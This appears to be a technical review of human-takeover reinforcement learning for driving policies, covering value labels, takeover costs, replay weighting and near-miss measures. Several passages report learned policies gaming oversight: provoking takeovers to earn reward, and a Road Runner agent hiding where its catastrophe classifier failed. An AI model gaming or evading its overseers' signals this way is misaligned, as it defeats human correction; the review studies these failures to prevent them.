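*Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) explains why giving the human's action a reward of +1 and the rejected action a reward of −1 doesn't work. A one-step update needs the state that followed the action, and nobody knows what would have followed the rejected one. Carrying it out to see would defeat the purpose of the takeover. HIRL uses the state that followed the human's action instead, so its values describe driving with a human who is always ready to step in.

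A label on the critic's value needs no next state. Li, Peng and Zhou (2022), in *Efficient Learning of Safe Driving Policy via Human-AI Copilot Optimization*, use such labels in HACO, a method with no task reward at all. During a takeover, HACO records both the human's action aᴴ and the action aᴾ that the policy would have taken. Its critic minimises

(y − Q(s, a))² + I × [Q(s, aᴾ) − Q(s, aᴴ)]

Here a is the executed action, and I is 1 during a takeover and 0 otherwise. The second term raises the value of the human's action and lowers the value of the rejected action. The first term is a squared TD error without the reward. Its target y is the discounted value of the next state plus soft actor-critic's bonus for randomness. This term spreads the human's preferences from takeover states to states where nobody intervened.

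The second term alone has no minimum, because widening the gap between the two values always lowers it. Proxy value propagation, the method of Peng and colleagues, sets fixed targets of +1 and −1 instead:

(Q(s, aᴴ) − 1)² + (Q(s, aᴾ) + 1)²

Multiplied out, this is

Q(s, aᴴ)² + Q(s, aᴾ)² + 2[Q(s, aᴾ) − Q(s, aᴴ)] + 2

The bracket is the same difference as in HACO, and the two squares stop the values from growing without limit. Peng and colleagues add a reward-free TD error for all transitions, including those from the policy's own driving:

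(Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, π(s′)))²

The critic now learns a value of −1 for holding speed at the truck, without needing a crash. As long as the policy would still hold its speed there, the step before gets 0.99 × (−1) = −0.99 and a step ten steps earlier gets about −0.90, so the approach no longer has the same value as an open road.

The sign changes once the policy has learned to brake, because the critic then propagates back the +1 label of the human's action and the approach to the truck gets +0.99. This is reasonable if braking at that gap always works, but the label is also +1 if the human barely avoided the truck. The method records which action the human preferred, but not how dangerous the situation was.

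Both additions seem to matter. When Peng and colleagues removed the TD error in a MetaDrive test, the policy reached its destination in 22% of drives, versus 86% with the full method. In CARLA, using the difference without the squares reduced the success rate from 73% to 27%. Each reduced version appears to have had only one training run, because human time was scarce, but the gaps are large.

### Why rescue has to cost something

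A policy can learn to provoke takeovers if it is rewarded when the human drives. In a preliminary experiment, Peng and colleagues gave a reward of +1 for every step on which the human was driving. The policy learned to misbehave constantly, because this made the human take control and earned the reward.

HACO showed the same behaviour when Li and colleagues removed the safeguard against it. The policy drove straight for the edge of the road and never reached its destination in testing. During training, driving at the edge had led to a takeover, which was followed by actions with high values. The critic had therefore learned values that depended on a human taking over, and no human did so in testing.

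The full version of HACO therefore charges the policy for causing a takeover. The cost depends on the angle between the two actions, treated as arrows with a steering and an acceleration component:

C = 1 − (aᴾ · aᴴ) / (‖aᴾ‖ ‖aᴴ‖)

If the human brakes while the policy would have accelerated straight ahead, the arrows point in opposite directions and the cost is 2. If both brake but the policy also steers slightly, the cost is close to 0. The formula ignores the length of the arrows, so the cost is 0 even if the human brakes hard and the policy would have braked only lightly.

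HACO charges this cost only at takeover onset, and it charges the policy's own action, unlike the penalty of Wu and colleagues. A second critic, Qᴵ, learns the discounted sum of future costs. The actor then maximises

Q(s, a) − α log π(a|s) − Qᴵ(s, a)

where the middle term rewards randomness.

Li and colleagues also tried a flat cost of 1 for every takeover, and the policy learned to stay at its starting point. They suspect that takeovers often came late, so the flat cost penalised actions that were already correct and that the angle-based cost would not have penalised. The stationary policy had a success rate of zero, but its collision cost was lower than the full system's, at 0.42 per drive compared with 0.79.

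Proxy value propagation has no separate takeover cost. It relies on the −1 label to make the action that provokes a takeover unattractive.

*HAIM-DRL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) extends the approach to the traffic behind the car. The automated car leads a line of human-driven vehicles, and any sudden braking travels down the line. The method also learns values from takeovers without a task reward. It uses an explicit cost to discourage takeovers, as in HACO, and an implicit cost to discourage disturbing the following vehicles. Huang and colleagues report better safety, learning efficiency and traffic flow than with traditional methods.

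The implicit cost adds information that a takeover lacks, since a supervisor watching the road ahead may not notice a queue forming behind. It could also conflict with what the takeover teaches. If the car should brake hard for a sudden obstacle, the takeover cost favours braking and the implicit cost discourages it, so the outcome depends on their relative sizes.

### What the MetaDrive results show

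Li and colleagues tested HACO on 50 MetaDrive scenes not used in training. The table compares their results with later ones from Peng and colleagues, who ran HACO and proxy value propagation (PVP) with three kinds of control device. Success means reaching the destination, and the collision cost is an average per test drive. Soft actor-critic (SAC) was trained without a human but with a reward that penalises collisions.

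| Method | Reported by | Training steps | Steps driven by human | Success | Collision cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC | Li and colleagues | 1,000,000 | none | 0.82 | 0.73 |
| HACO, steering wheel | Li and colleagues | 30,000 | 8,300 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| HACO, steering wheel | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 21,200 | 0.36 | 1.45 |
| HACO, keyboard | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 19,200 | 0.14 | 1.65 |
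| HACO, gamepad | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 28,400 | 0.00 | 1.97 |
| PVP, steering wheel | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 10,300 | 0.81 | 1.54 |
| PVP, keyboard | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 14,600 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| PVP, gamepad | Peng and colleagues | 40,000 | 7,400 | 0.92 | 1.31 |

In its original test, HACO learned in about 50 minutes from a thirtieth of the data SAC needed. It had 30 safety violations during training, compared with about 2,770 for SAC. HG-DAgger, which copies the human's corrections, reached only 4% success with 50,000 steps.

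The finished HACO and PVP policies in the table all had a higher collision cost than SAC, even where their success rate was higher. This is possible because a car in this benchmark can hit something and still arrive. PVP with a gamepad reached the destination in 92% of drives, with a collision cost of 1.31 per drive. The human drivers whose demonstrations Peng and colleagues recorded had a cost of 0.39.

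The later HACO results are also much worse than the original one, even with a steering wheel. The two papers share several authors, so unfamiliarity with the method probably doesn't explain the gap. Peng and colleagues note that people tend to push a gamepad's stick to its limits and that nothing in HACO stops it from overvaluing such extreme actions. This may explain the gamepad result, but not the drop from 0.83 to 0.36 with a wheel. The person supervising may matter as much as the device. In the original study, training with a human who intervened less often and for longer gave a success rate of only 40%.

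Peng and colleagues report the best checkpoint from each training run, which inflates the results for all the methods. PVP's advantage over HACO can't be attributed to its labels alone, because PVP, unlike HACO, has no randomness in its driving and draws half of every batch from takeover data.

Li and colleagues also acknowledge that HACO learned to drive slowly and to yield often at intersections. People usually rescue a car by slowing it down, so the training data linked human approval with low speed, and its normal driving got worse.

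### Using only the takeover signal

HACO and PVP assume that the human's action is worth imitating, but RLIF, a method by Luo and colleagues, does not. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), a paper on robot learning, RLIF gives a negative reward when a takeover begins and applies off-policy reinforcement learning, so the correction need not be near-optimal. The takeover is a usable signal even if the supervisor swerves clumsily.

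Suppose the reward is −1 at each takeover onset and 0 at every other step. The best possible return is 0, and any policy that never causes a takeover achieves it. This includes a policy that parks the car safely and stays there, unless the supervisor also takes over when the car is stuck. Progress, comfort and traffic rules affect the reward only if the supervisor takes over because of them.

Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning, gets more information from the same supervision by counting the absence of a takeover as approval. They argue that learning the best action everywhere would require asking the expert everywhere, while learning what is good enough requires much less expert input. Their method therefore looks for a boundary in the critic's values that separates acceptable behaviour from the rest.

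The method uses each drive to constrain those values. Stretches without a takeover should fall on the good side of the boundary and takeovers on the bad side. It then pools the constraints from all drives so far, updates the critic and sends the car out again.

These constraints also give information about the approach to danger. On a race track, the expert leaves the car alone near the middle and takes over near the edge. The policy can learn from this both to stay near the middle and to recover from the edge.

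In real and simulated driving tests, the method learned to avoid collisions from scratch with a few hundred samples of expert control, about one minute of driving. This excludes the time the expert spent watching, and avoiding collisions is only part of driving. Because the method counts the absence of a takeover as approval, it may also label a mistake made just before a late takeover as good enough.

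### Avoiding danger or avoiding interruption

All these methods treat a takeover as a sign that something was wrong, but what counts as wrong depends on the supervisor's instructions. In the Atari experiments, the overseers blocked only actions they considered catastrophic and let poor play continue. Peng and colleagues encouraged participants to take over in danger, when the car broke a traffic rule, or whenever they themselves would have driven differently. A policy trained with supervisors who block only catastrophes learns to avoid those the supervisors can recognise. If supervisors also take over whenever they would have driven differently, the policy learns their taste in driving as well, and the takeover signal doesn't show which takeovers concerned safety.

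A policy can also avoid interruption while the danger remains. In Road Runner, a program that dies at the right moment gets to repeat the first level, where points are easier to earn. HIRL's classifier initially blocked this trick. After 16 million frames, the program found another version of it, moving to the top right corner of the screen and waiting there for its pursuer to kill it. The classifier failed to detect the danger in this unusual position, and the death rate rose almost to its unsupervised level. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's training labels, and the retrained version cut deaths by a factor of 20.

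The program had no reason to avoid deaths that the classifier missed, because dying still earned points and only a block brought a penalty. A driving policy would have the same problem if takeovers were its only reward signal. It might learn to pass close to cyclists whenever they were outside the supervisor's view.

A separate collision penalty, which Wu and colleagues keep, closes part of this gap because it applies whether or not the human noticed the danger. Peng and colleagues added the simulator's reward, which includes a collision penalty, to their method. The collision cost in testing fell from 0.90 to 0.77 per drive, but the success rate also fell, from 86% to 76%. The figures for the combined version appear to come from a single training run, so either difference could be due to chance.

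## How much more often should takeover data be replayed?

A penalty or a label affects training only when the algorithm draws the transition that carries it. Takeover steps make up 1% of the 30,000 transitions in the example buffer, so uniform sampling draws only about one per batch. To replay them more often, a designer can reserve a larger share of each batch for takeover steps, add a fixed bonus to their priority, or calculate the bonus from the critic's values.

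### An equal share for the human

Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, tested the simplest rule. People watched a simulated robot arm in a web browser and used a smartphone to take over when it got into trouble. The program kept takeover steps and the robot's own steps in separate datasets, drew the same number from each, and trained the policy to copy both. This method, intervention-weighted regression, multiplies the weight of each takeover step by

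α = (number of the policy's own steps) / (number of takeover steps)

In the example buffer, α is 29,700 / 300 = 99.

Mandlekar and colleagues observed that people tend to take over at bottlenecks, where only a precise sequence of actions will work, such as when the robot arm has to push a rod through a ring. A takeover therefore shows both where the bottleneck is and how to get through it. The researchers keep the robot's own steps in the training data so that the new policy stays close to the old one and doesn't start making different mistakes.

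On the rod-and-ring task, Mandlekar and colleagues separated the effect of the weighting from that of the data. One operator collected three datasets, each while supervising policies trained by a different rule. They then applied all three rules to each dataset. The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over three training runs.

| Training rule | Data collected under "human steps only" | Data collected under uniform sampling | Data collected under equal shares |
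|---|---|---|---|
| Human steps only (HG-DAgger) | 75.3 | 72.0 | 81.3 |
| All steps, uniform sampling | 80.0 | 74.7 | 86.0 |
| All steps, equal shares | 87.3 | 84.7 | 87.3 |

Equal shares did best on every dataset, but the gain over uniform sampling ranged from 1.3 to 10 points. On the dataset collected with uniform sampling, the policy succeeded 74.7% of the time when trained with uniform sampling and 84.7% with equal shares. On the dataset collected with equal shares, the rates were 86.0% and 87.3%. Equal shares may therefore have helped partly by producing better policies during collection, which changed where the operator took over. The weighting made little difference on the better dataset, and with one operator and three runs, the 1.3-point gap could easily be chance.

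The benefit may be smaller in driving. Mandlekar and colleagues note that driving tolerates small errors, because many steering angles keep a car on the road. Their method also copies what the robot did just before each takeover, which they see as an advantage because the policy returns to places where it has human corrections to follow. In driving, this is a drawback because it can lead the car back to near-collisions.

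### Two buffers and a critic

Reinforcement learning can use the same rule. *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2023) introduced RLPD, an off-policy algorithm that learns from earlier recordings and its own experience. *SERL* (2024), a software package for robot learning that builds on RLPD, explains that RLPD draws half of each batch from the earlier data and half from the policy's own replay buffer. RLPD also makes several updates per time step and normalises the critic's internal signals to keep its estimates stable.

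RLPD's results were not very sensitive to the share of earlier data. Reducing it from 50% to 25% slightly improved the final score on one simulated walking task, but made results more variable and learning slower on tasks with sparse rewards. These tests mixed in whole recorded datasets, which are much larger and more varied than a handful of takeovers.

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extended this approach to live corrections in a system called HIL-SERL. According to *UniIntervene++*, HIL-SERL stores each takeover step in both buffers. In the driving example, one buffer would hold all 30,000 transitions and the other would hold the 300 takeover steps. A takeover step can enter the batch from either buffer, so the algorithm would draw it 1 + 30,000 / 300 = 101 times as often as an ordinary step.

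The factor is much smaller when humans intervene often. *E2HiL* (Deng, Lin and colleagues, 2026) ran HIL-SERL on six tasks with a real robot arm, and humans were in control for 59% of the steps. At that rate, the same calculation gives a factor of about 2.7. The success of equal shares on robot arms is therefore weak evidence that a hundredfold increase would be safe in driving.

Giving human data an equal share also doesn't guarantee one for takeovers, because the second buffer usually contains full demonstrations too. *ReF-HIL* (2026), for example, began training on each of five robot tasks with 20 successful human demonstrations. If demonstrations made up nine tenths of the second buffer, only 6.4 of the 64 samples drawn from it would be takeover steps, on average.

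Gulcehre, Paine and colleagues (2019) found in *Making Efficient Use of Demonstrations to Solve Hard Exploration Problems* that much smaller shares of demonstration data worked best. Their agent had to solve puzzles in a simulated 3D world, such as knocking a ball off a plinth and using it to open a door, and often received no reward until the end. Each item in a batch came from the demonstrations with a fixed probability. Across a wide variety of tasks, the best probability was very small but not zero, and good performance depended on being able to set it so low that an average batch contained less than one demonstration.

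Gulcehre and colleagues explain that the demonstrations guided the agent's exploration. Once the agent has found the reward itself, its own data also contain successes, so it probably needs to replay few demonstrations. A supervised driving policy may never recover from danger by itself, in which case takeovers are its only examples of recovery. This is a reason to replay takeovers more often than such demonstrations, but it doesn't determine how much more often.

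A fixed share also treats all human samples alike. *Active Advantage-Aligned Online Reinforcement Learning with Offline Data* (2025) criticises RLPD for this, arguing that it can miss vital transitions and waste draws on redundant ones.

### A fixed bonus in the priority

*Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (Hester, Vecerik and colleagues, 2017) lets the share of human data replayed vary during training. Its algorithm, DQfD, keeps demonstrations and the agent's own experience in one prioritised replay buffer. It adds a constant to each priority, and this constant can be larger for demonstrations. New data can overwrite the agent's old experience but never the demonstrations, so a rare event in the demonstrations stays available throughout training.

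Suppose the bonus for human samples is 1, the TD error is 0.5 on every sample, and α, now the exponent in prioritised replay, is 0.6. The algorithm draws a human sample (1.5 / 0.5)^0.6 ≈ 1.9 times as often as an ordinary one. If all the errors later fall to 0.05, the factor rises to (1.05 / 0.05)^0.6 ≈ 6.2. A fixed bonus therefore gives human data a larger share of the batch as the critic improves, even if the critic has nothing more to learn from those samples.

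On 41 of 42 Atari games, DQfD scored higher over the first million steps than a strong algorithm that had no demonstrations. But DQfD also trained on the demonstrations before it started playing, and its loss included a term for copying the human, so the comparison doesn't show how much the priority bonus contributed.

### A bonus that depends on the critic

Wu and colleagues call their driving system PHIL, for prioritised human-in-the-loop reinforcement learning. Its priority rule gives a larger bonus to human actions that the critic rates above the policy's choice. For a human sample, the priority is

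p = |δ| + ε + exp[Q(s, aᴴ) − Q(s, π(s))]

The difference in brackets is the advantage of the human's action over the one the current policy would choose. Ordinary samples don't have the exponential term. As in standard prioritised replay, the probability of drawing a sample is proportional to p^α.

With a TD error of 0.5, ε = 0.001 and α = 0.6, an ordinary sample has a priority of 0.501. A human sample with zero advantage has a priority of 1.501, so PHIL draws it (1.501 / 0.501)^0.6 ≈ 1.9 times as often. At an advantage of +3, the exponential term is about 20.1 and the factor is 9.3. At −3, the term is about 0.05 and the factor is 1.06. PHIL therefore draws a seemingly bad correction about as often as an ordinary transition, but not less often.

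The next table applies these factors to the example buffer, assuming that all 300 takeover steps have the same advantage and every sample has a TD error of 0.5.

| Sampling rule | Draws of a takeover step relative to an ordinary step | Takeover steps in a batch of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 | 1.28 |
| PHIL, advantage −3 | 1.06 | 1.35 |
| PHIL, advantage 0 | 1.9 | 2.45 |
| PHIL, advantage +3 | 9.3 | 11 |
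| Quarter share, separate buffers | 33 | 32 |
| Equal share, separate buffers | 99 | 64 |

The exponential makes PHIL sensitive to reward scale. Multiplying every reward by ten doesn't change which policy is best, but it makes the critic's values and TD errors ten times as large. An advantage of 3 becomes 30, and PHIL would draw that sample about 25 million times as often as an ordinary one. Dividing the original rewards by ten instead would turn advantages of +3 and −3 into +0.3 and −0.3, which give factors of 7.3 and 5.2, so the rule would hardly distinguish good corrections from bad ones.

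In the truck example, where the penalty for a crash is 100, the true advantage of braking over holding speed is about 180. The exponential of 180 is too large for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use. Wu and colleagues set the rewards for success and collision at +10 and −10. A designer using other rewards would have to rescale the advantage or cap it.

The rule also relies on the critic before the critic has learned much. At the start of training, the advantages mostly reflect the network's random starting values. Later errors can do more harm. Suppose the critic still assigns a value of 95 to holding speed, as in the truck example, and 90 to braking. The advantage is −5 and the bonus is less than 0.01, so PHIL gives the correction almost no extra replay, although the critic is badly wrong about the action the human blocked. The TD error doesn't reveal this mistake either,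 because it concerns the braking that took place.

PHIL's onset penalty can have the same effect. In the earlier example, it lowered the value of braking to −4.3, compared with 4 for holding speed. The advantage is therefore −8.3, and the step where the human overruled the policy gets almost no bonus. A large TD error may still keep that step's priority high for a while.

Extra draws also account for only part of human samples' influence in PHIL. The published loss functions average the human samples and the ordinary samples in each batch separately, then add the two averages. If the program follows these formulas, the only human sample in a batch has as much weight in the critic's loss as the other 127 samples together. Drawing human samples more often would then mainly make their average less noisy and leave fewer batches without any. It would not increase their total weight in a batch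 that already had one.

Wu and colleagues make importance weights optional in the critic's loss. They say that β gradually falls to zero during training, which by their formula removes the correction. This is the opposite of the standard schedule, and late in training it would leave the critic with the bias that Schaul and colleagues try to remove.

### Testing the priority rule in CARLA

Wu and colleagues tested PHIL on two tasks in CARLA. In one, the car turned left from a side road into traffic that wouldn't yield, and the policy controlled only the pedals. In the other, the car followed dense traffic on a motorway, and the policy controlled only the steering. The policy took two consecutive bird's-eye images of the scene as input. The researchers trained each algorithm five times on each task, with up to 400 drives per run.

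The supervisor in these runs was a network that Wu and colleagues trained to imitate human driving collected in a simulator. It took over under the same conditions for every algorithm. Using a model made the comparison fairer, because a live supervisor might have behaved differently from one run to the next. But the results don't show how well the rule works with a supervisor who gets tired or reacts late.

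The closest competitor, IA-TD3, also copied human actions, penalised takeovers and used prioritised replay. It lacked PHIL's advantage bonus, so comparing the two shows the effect of the priority rule more clearly than comparing PHIL with an algorithm that had no human help. In the left-turn task, PHIL needed fewer than 50 drives to match the best final reward of any competitor, which Wu and colleagues describe as an improvement of over 700% in learning efficiency. In the motorway task, PHIL took 220 drives to match the competitors' best final distance, an improvement of over 120%.

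The finished policies differed less. Over 50 test drives in the left-turn task, PHIL travelled 21.28 metres on average before the drive ended, compared with 20.37 for IA-TD3. A completed turn was about 21 metres long, so PHIL could not have gone much further than IA-TD3. In a version of the motorway task with different traffic, IA-TD3 went slightly further than PHIL, 78.4 metres compared with 77.3.

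To test the rule, Wu and colleagues trained PHIL with three ways of setting the priority of human samples. One doubled the samples' TD error, another used only the exponential of the advantage, and the third was the full rule, which adds the two terms. PHIL learned faster with the doubled TD error than with the advantage alone, but its final performance was worse. The full rule did best on both tasks. They suggest that the advantage becomes useful later because the critic has to learn accurate values first. They also tried different weights for the advantage. With a tenth of the normal weight, PHIL learned faster but could end up performing worse. With a hundred times the normal weight, its final performance was similar, though it sometimes learned more slowly.

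These experiments change only the priorities and keep the copying loss and the takeover penalty, so they test the weighting directly. But they don't separate the effect of choosing better human samples from the effect of drawing more of them. At a TD error of 0.5, doubling the error makes PHIL draw a human sample about 1.5 times as often as an ordinary one, compared with 1.9 times under the full rule at zero advantage and 9.3 times at an advantage of +3. A fixed bonus that produced the same overall share of human samples might have worked as well. Wu and colleagues show the results as learning curves and don't give numerical effect sizes.

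The test of one buffer against two has a similar problem. PHIL learned faster with a single buffer than with separate buffers for human and ordinary data, even when both versions used the full priority rule. Wu and colleagues suspect that a single buffer can use small amounts of human data more flexibly. But their two-buffer version drew human samples in proportion to their share of all the data, so if 1% of the data came from the human, 1% of the samples did too. The priorities could only change which human samples it drew, while in a single buffer they could also increase the number. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about equal-share sampling, which would have drawn 50% of its samples from the human data.

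Wu and colleagues then replaced a third of the human model's actions with random ones to imitate an unskilled supervisor. They retrained the policies and tested them in six scenarios: the two original tasks, versions with noise added to the controls, and versions with different traffic. PHIL's average distance before failure hardly changed. IA-TD3's fell by 2.1%, while the average for HI-TD3, which doesn't copy human actions, rose by 3.6%.

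PHIL's priority rule could explain its resistance to bad guidance. Suppose 200 takeover steps contain good actions with an advantage of +3, and 100 contain random actions with an advantage of −3. The random actions are then a third of the human samples in the buffer, but only about 5% of those PHIL draws. However, the measured differences are small, and HI-TD3 improved with worse guidance, which suggests that chance could produce a change of a few per cent. Random actions are also easier to recognise as bad than a competent driver's plausible correction in the wrong situation.

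Both tasks placed the car in a difficult scene on every drive, so the experiments can't show whether replaying takeovers more often harms performance on ordinary roads. They were also probably too short to fill the replay buffer, which could hold 100,000 transitions. At the target speeds, 400 drives produce about 17,000 transitions in the left-turn task and 53,000 in the motorway task. The experiments therefore probably don't show how PHIL performs once the buffer starts losing old takeovers, as it would in long use.

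### Reducing the weight of doubtful samples

Tian, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Based Dynamic Weighted Experience Replay for Human-in-the-Loop Deep Reinforcement Learning*, aim to favour human samples and give less weight to machine samples the network was uncertain about. They measure uncertainty by running the network repeatedly with random parts switched off and calculating how much its outputs vary. If the uncertainty reaches a threshold, a human takes over. Although the method is called weighted experience replay, the weights multiply each sample's loss and don't change how often the algorithm draws it.

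If the buffer contains Nₘ machine samples and Nₕ human samples, each human sample has a weight of 1 / (Nₘ + Nₕ). The machine samples share a total weight of Nₘ / (Nₘ + Nₕ), with less going to the uncertain ones. The average machine sample therefore has the same weight as a human sample, so no threshold can keep all the machine weights below the human weights, although Tian and colleagues say a suitable one does. With two machine samples and one human sample, for example, the machine weights might be 0.50 and 0.17, while the human weight is 0.33. The method favours human samples over uncertain machine samples, but it gives the least uncertain machine samples more weight than the human ones.

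Tian and colleagues tested the method on Lunar Lander, a simple spacecraft simulation, and assumed that humans act optimally. The method landed in 84.9% of attempts, compared with 74.3% for PHIL. Most of the gain came from fewer timeouts. The method crashed slightly more often than PHIL, in 9.0% of attempts compared with 8.3%. It also differed from PHIL in when the human took over, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the weights.

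The best weight for human data may also change during training. Sygkounas, Athanasiadis and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Double Deep Q-network*, tested this in simulated driving with a policy that controlled only the steering. When a human intervened, the critic's loss compared the training target with a mixture of two values:

λQ(s, human action) + (1 − λ)Q(s, policy's action)

Lowering λ from 1 to 0 during training worked best. A constant λ of 0.5 worked worst, even worse than giving human actions no weight. Sygkounas and colleagues attribute this to conflict between the human's and the policy's inputs. The formula suggests a more specific problem, which is that the target describes what happened after the human's action, but with λ = 0.5 it also trains the value of an action the car didn't carry out. The human experiments are weak evidence on how long a designer should keep favouring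 takeovers, because they had only two runs per setting and the interventions came at regular intervals instead of in response to danger.

Deng and colleagues go further and remove some human samples from the actor's training altogether. E2HiL, their addition to HIL-SERL, tries to stop the policy from settling too early on one way of acting. It estimates how training on each sample would change the policy's entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. The estimate is

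c = −η Cov[log π(a|s), π(a|s)A(s, a)]

Here η is the learning rate, and A(s, a) measures how much better action a is than the policy's average choice, including the bonus for randomness. The covariance measures how the two quantities in brackets vary together across actions drawn from the policy. Suppose the policy brakes with probability 0.8 and holds its speed with probability 0.2. If the critic gives braking the higher value, training makes braking more likely and entropy falls. If the critic gives holding speed the higher value, the probabilities move closer together and entropy rises.

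In each batch, E2HiL keeps the samples whose estimated effect on entropy, ignoring its sign, lies between the 5th and 90th percentiles. This removes samples that would barely affect entropy and those that would change it most abruptly. The actor trains on about 109 of 128 samples, while the critic trains on all of them. Because the limits are percentiles, multiplying all the estimates by the same number doesn't change the selection, so E2HiL avoids the extreme sensitivity to scale that PHIL's exponential has.

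Most of the removed samples came from human interventions. On one task, their average covariance had a magnitude of 10.3, compared with 0.2 for the robot's own samples. Across the six robot-arm tasks, adding E2HiL to HIL-SERL raised the average success rate from 66.7% to 84.2%. The share of steps under human control fell from 59.4% to 50.0%.

Deng and colleagues also compared E2HiL on a block-insertion task with standard prioritised replay and with a version that dropped the same proportion of samples at random. Neither improved nearly as much. The random version is a useful control because it separates the effect of choosing which samples to drop from the effect of having fewer samples, which PHIL's experiments don't do. But the comparison covers only one robot task.

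In a driving emergency, the critic may assign very different values to braking and accelerating. Large value differences can produce a large estimated effect on entropy, so E2HiL's filter might exclude the most dangerous moments from the actor's training. The filter also removes about 15% of every batch, even if all the samples are useful. The designer of a driving system would need to check which takeovers the filter removes before relying on it.

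### Overfitting to a few takeovers

Replaying takeover data more often repeats the same examples without adding new ones. In the example buffer, the 300 takeover steps come from only ten takeovers. If the algorithm draws one batch per driving step and fills half of each batch with takeover data, it replays each takeover step 6,400 times over 30,000 steps, compared with 128 times under uniform sampling. The 64 takeover samples in a batch include about six steps from each takeover, often with nearly identical images.

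With so few events, the networks can fit details that have nothing to do with the danger. If a human once braked behind a white truck near a bridge, the actor may learn to brake for white trucks or for bridges. The critic may likewise memorize ten particular outcomes without learning which closing speeds are dangerous. The training loss on takeovers is then low, although the policy has learned little that would help with a different truck on a different road.

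TD-error priorities offer some protection against overfitting, because a step's priority falls once the critic can predict it. A fixed share offers none. PHIL's bonus also persists, since it is still 1 when the policy copies the human exactly and the advantage is zero. Hester and colleagues, who keep their demonstrations permanently, add a penalty on large network weights to reduce overfitting to their small dataset. The penalty makes memorising harder but doesn't add situations missing from the data.

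A designer can check for overfitting by holding out some takeovers as a test set. Each of these takeovers has to be held out whole, since the network could otherwise train on a nearly identical image taken a tenth of a second before a test image. If the error on the held-out takeovers rises while the training error keeps falling, the policy needs more varied takeovers or less replay of the old ones. One way to reduce replay is to limit how many times each takeover step can be drawn. With a limit of 1,000 draws over 30,000 batches, the 300 steps in the example would fill about ten places in each batch instead of 64, and takeovers could fill more places as new ones arrived.

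## How is a near miss measured and fed into learning?

Ten takeovers are few examples to learn from. Near misses are more common than crashes, and a program can find them in any driving record. But the designer has to choose how to measure risk, and the policy will learn to lower that measure whether or not doing so makes crashes less likely.

### Three measures of one close call

Suppose a car travelling at 20 m/s is 30 metres behind a truck travelling at 10 m/s. Neither driver brakes. After two seconds the truck leaves the lane for a slip road, and the car passes behind it.

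With a gap d and a closing speed Δv, time to collision (TTC) is

TTC = d / Δv

The deceleration rate to avoid a crash (DRAC) is the constant braking that would bring the car down to the truck's speed just as the gap closes:

DRAC = Δv² / 2d

Post-encroachment time (PET) is the time between the moment the first road user leaves a shared patch of road and the moment the second one reaches it:

PET = t(second arrives) − t(first leaves)

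| Time | Gap | TTC | DRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 30 m | 3.0 s | 1.7 m/s² |
| 1 s | 20 m | 2.0 s | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 s | 10 m | 1.0 s | 5.0 m/s² |

When the truck clears the lane, the car is 10 metres behind it and covers that distance in half a second, so the PET is 0.5 seconds. Light braking would have been enough at the start, but two seconds later the car would have needed to brake hard.

TTC and DRAC both assume that the truck keeps its speed. If the truck had braked at 5 m/s² from the start, the car would have needed to brake at 5 m/s² as well, three times the figure in the first row. The two measures also miss tailgating. A car five metres behind a truck at the same speed has a closing speed of zero, so its TTC is infinite and its DRAC is zero.

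If the program ignores lanes, it can raise a false alarm for a slow truck in the next lane, which has a TTC of three seconds even though the car will drive past it. But if the program counts only objects in the car's own path, it misses a cyclist whom the car passes with 20 centimetres to spare.

For a crossing pedestrian, timing matters more than distance. Suppose a car at 15 m/s is 30 metres from a pedestrian who will clear its path in 1.8 seconds. The car arrives after 2 seconds, so at constant speeds they don't collide and the time to collision (TTC) is undefined. The post-encroachment time (PET), the gap between the pedestrian leaving the car's path and the car arriving, is only 0.2 seconds. If the pedestrian hesitates for half a second, the car hits them. PET captures this danger, but it is known only after both have passed, so a designer can use it to label stored transitions but the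 policy can't use it as a warning. It also ignores speed, so a gap of 0.2 seconds counts the same at 5 m/s as at 25 m/s.

None of the three measures works for an object that the sensors can't detect. If a parked van hides a child, the measured risk is zero until the child steps out. A simulator has the child's position, so a designer can calculate the reward from it even though the policy can't observe the child. Over many drives, the critic can then learn the average penalty for passing parked vans at speed.

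### Do near misses predict crashes?

Traffic-safety researchers have long studied near misses because crashes are too rare to provide enough data quickly. In the 100-Car study, 102 drivers covered two million miles in instrumented cars. *Analysis of factors affecting crash under risk scenarios* draws 68 crashes and 760 near-crashes from that study, or about 11 near-crashes per crash. *Crashing Left vs. Right* reports 1,465 crashes and 2,272 near-crashes from SHRP 2, a later and larger American study, or fewer than two per crash. Definitions probably explain part of the difference, since SHRP 2 counts a single tyre leaving the roadway as a crash.

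In *Evaluating the Relationship Between Near-Crashes and Crashes*, Guo, Klauer and McGill (2010) used the 100-Car data to test whether near-crashes can stand in for crashes. They report that factors that often contributed to one generally also contributed to the other. Adding near-crashes to the crash data made the estimates of each factor's risk more precise, but consistently too low. A policy that learned from near misses alone might therefore learn which situations are dangerous but underestimate the danger.

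A more recent paper, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), uses a cruder signal, hard braking. It compares one month of hard braking recorded through Google's Android Auto with ten years of police-reported crashes in California and Virginia. Road segments with hard braking outnumbered those with reported crashes by 18 to 1. In both states, segments with more hard braking also had more crashes, after adjustment for road type, ramps and lanes.

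The strength of this link varied widely. The coefficient on the logarithm of the braking rate was 0.23 in Virginia and 0.02 in California. Assuming natural logarithms, a segment with twice as much hard braking had a crash rate about 17% higher in Virginia but only 1.4% higher in California. Segments with no hard braking had slightly more crashes than those with the lowest nonzero rates. Li, Shahane and colleagues attribute this to too little traffic for a hard-braking event to be recorded. Similarly, a lack of near misses is weak evidence that a policy drives safely on a road where it has hardly driven.

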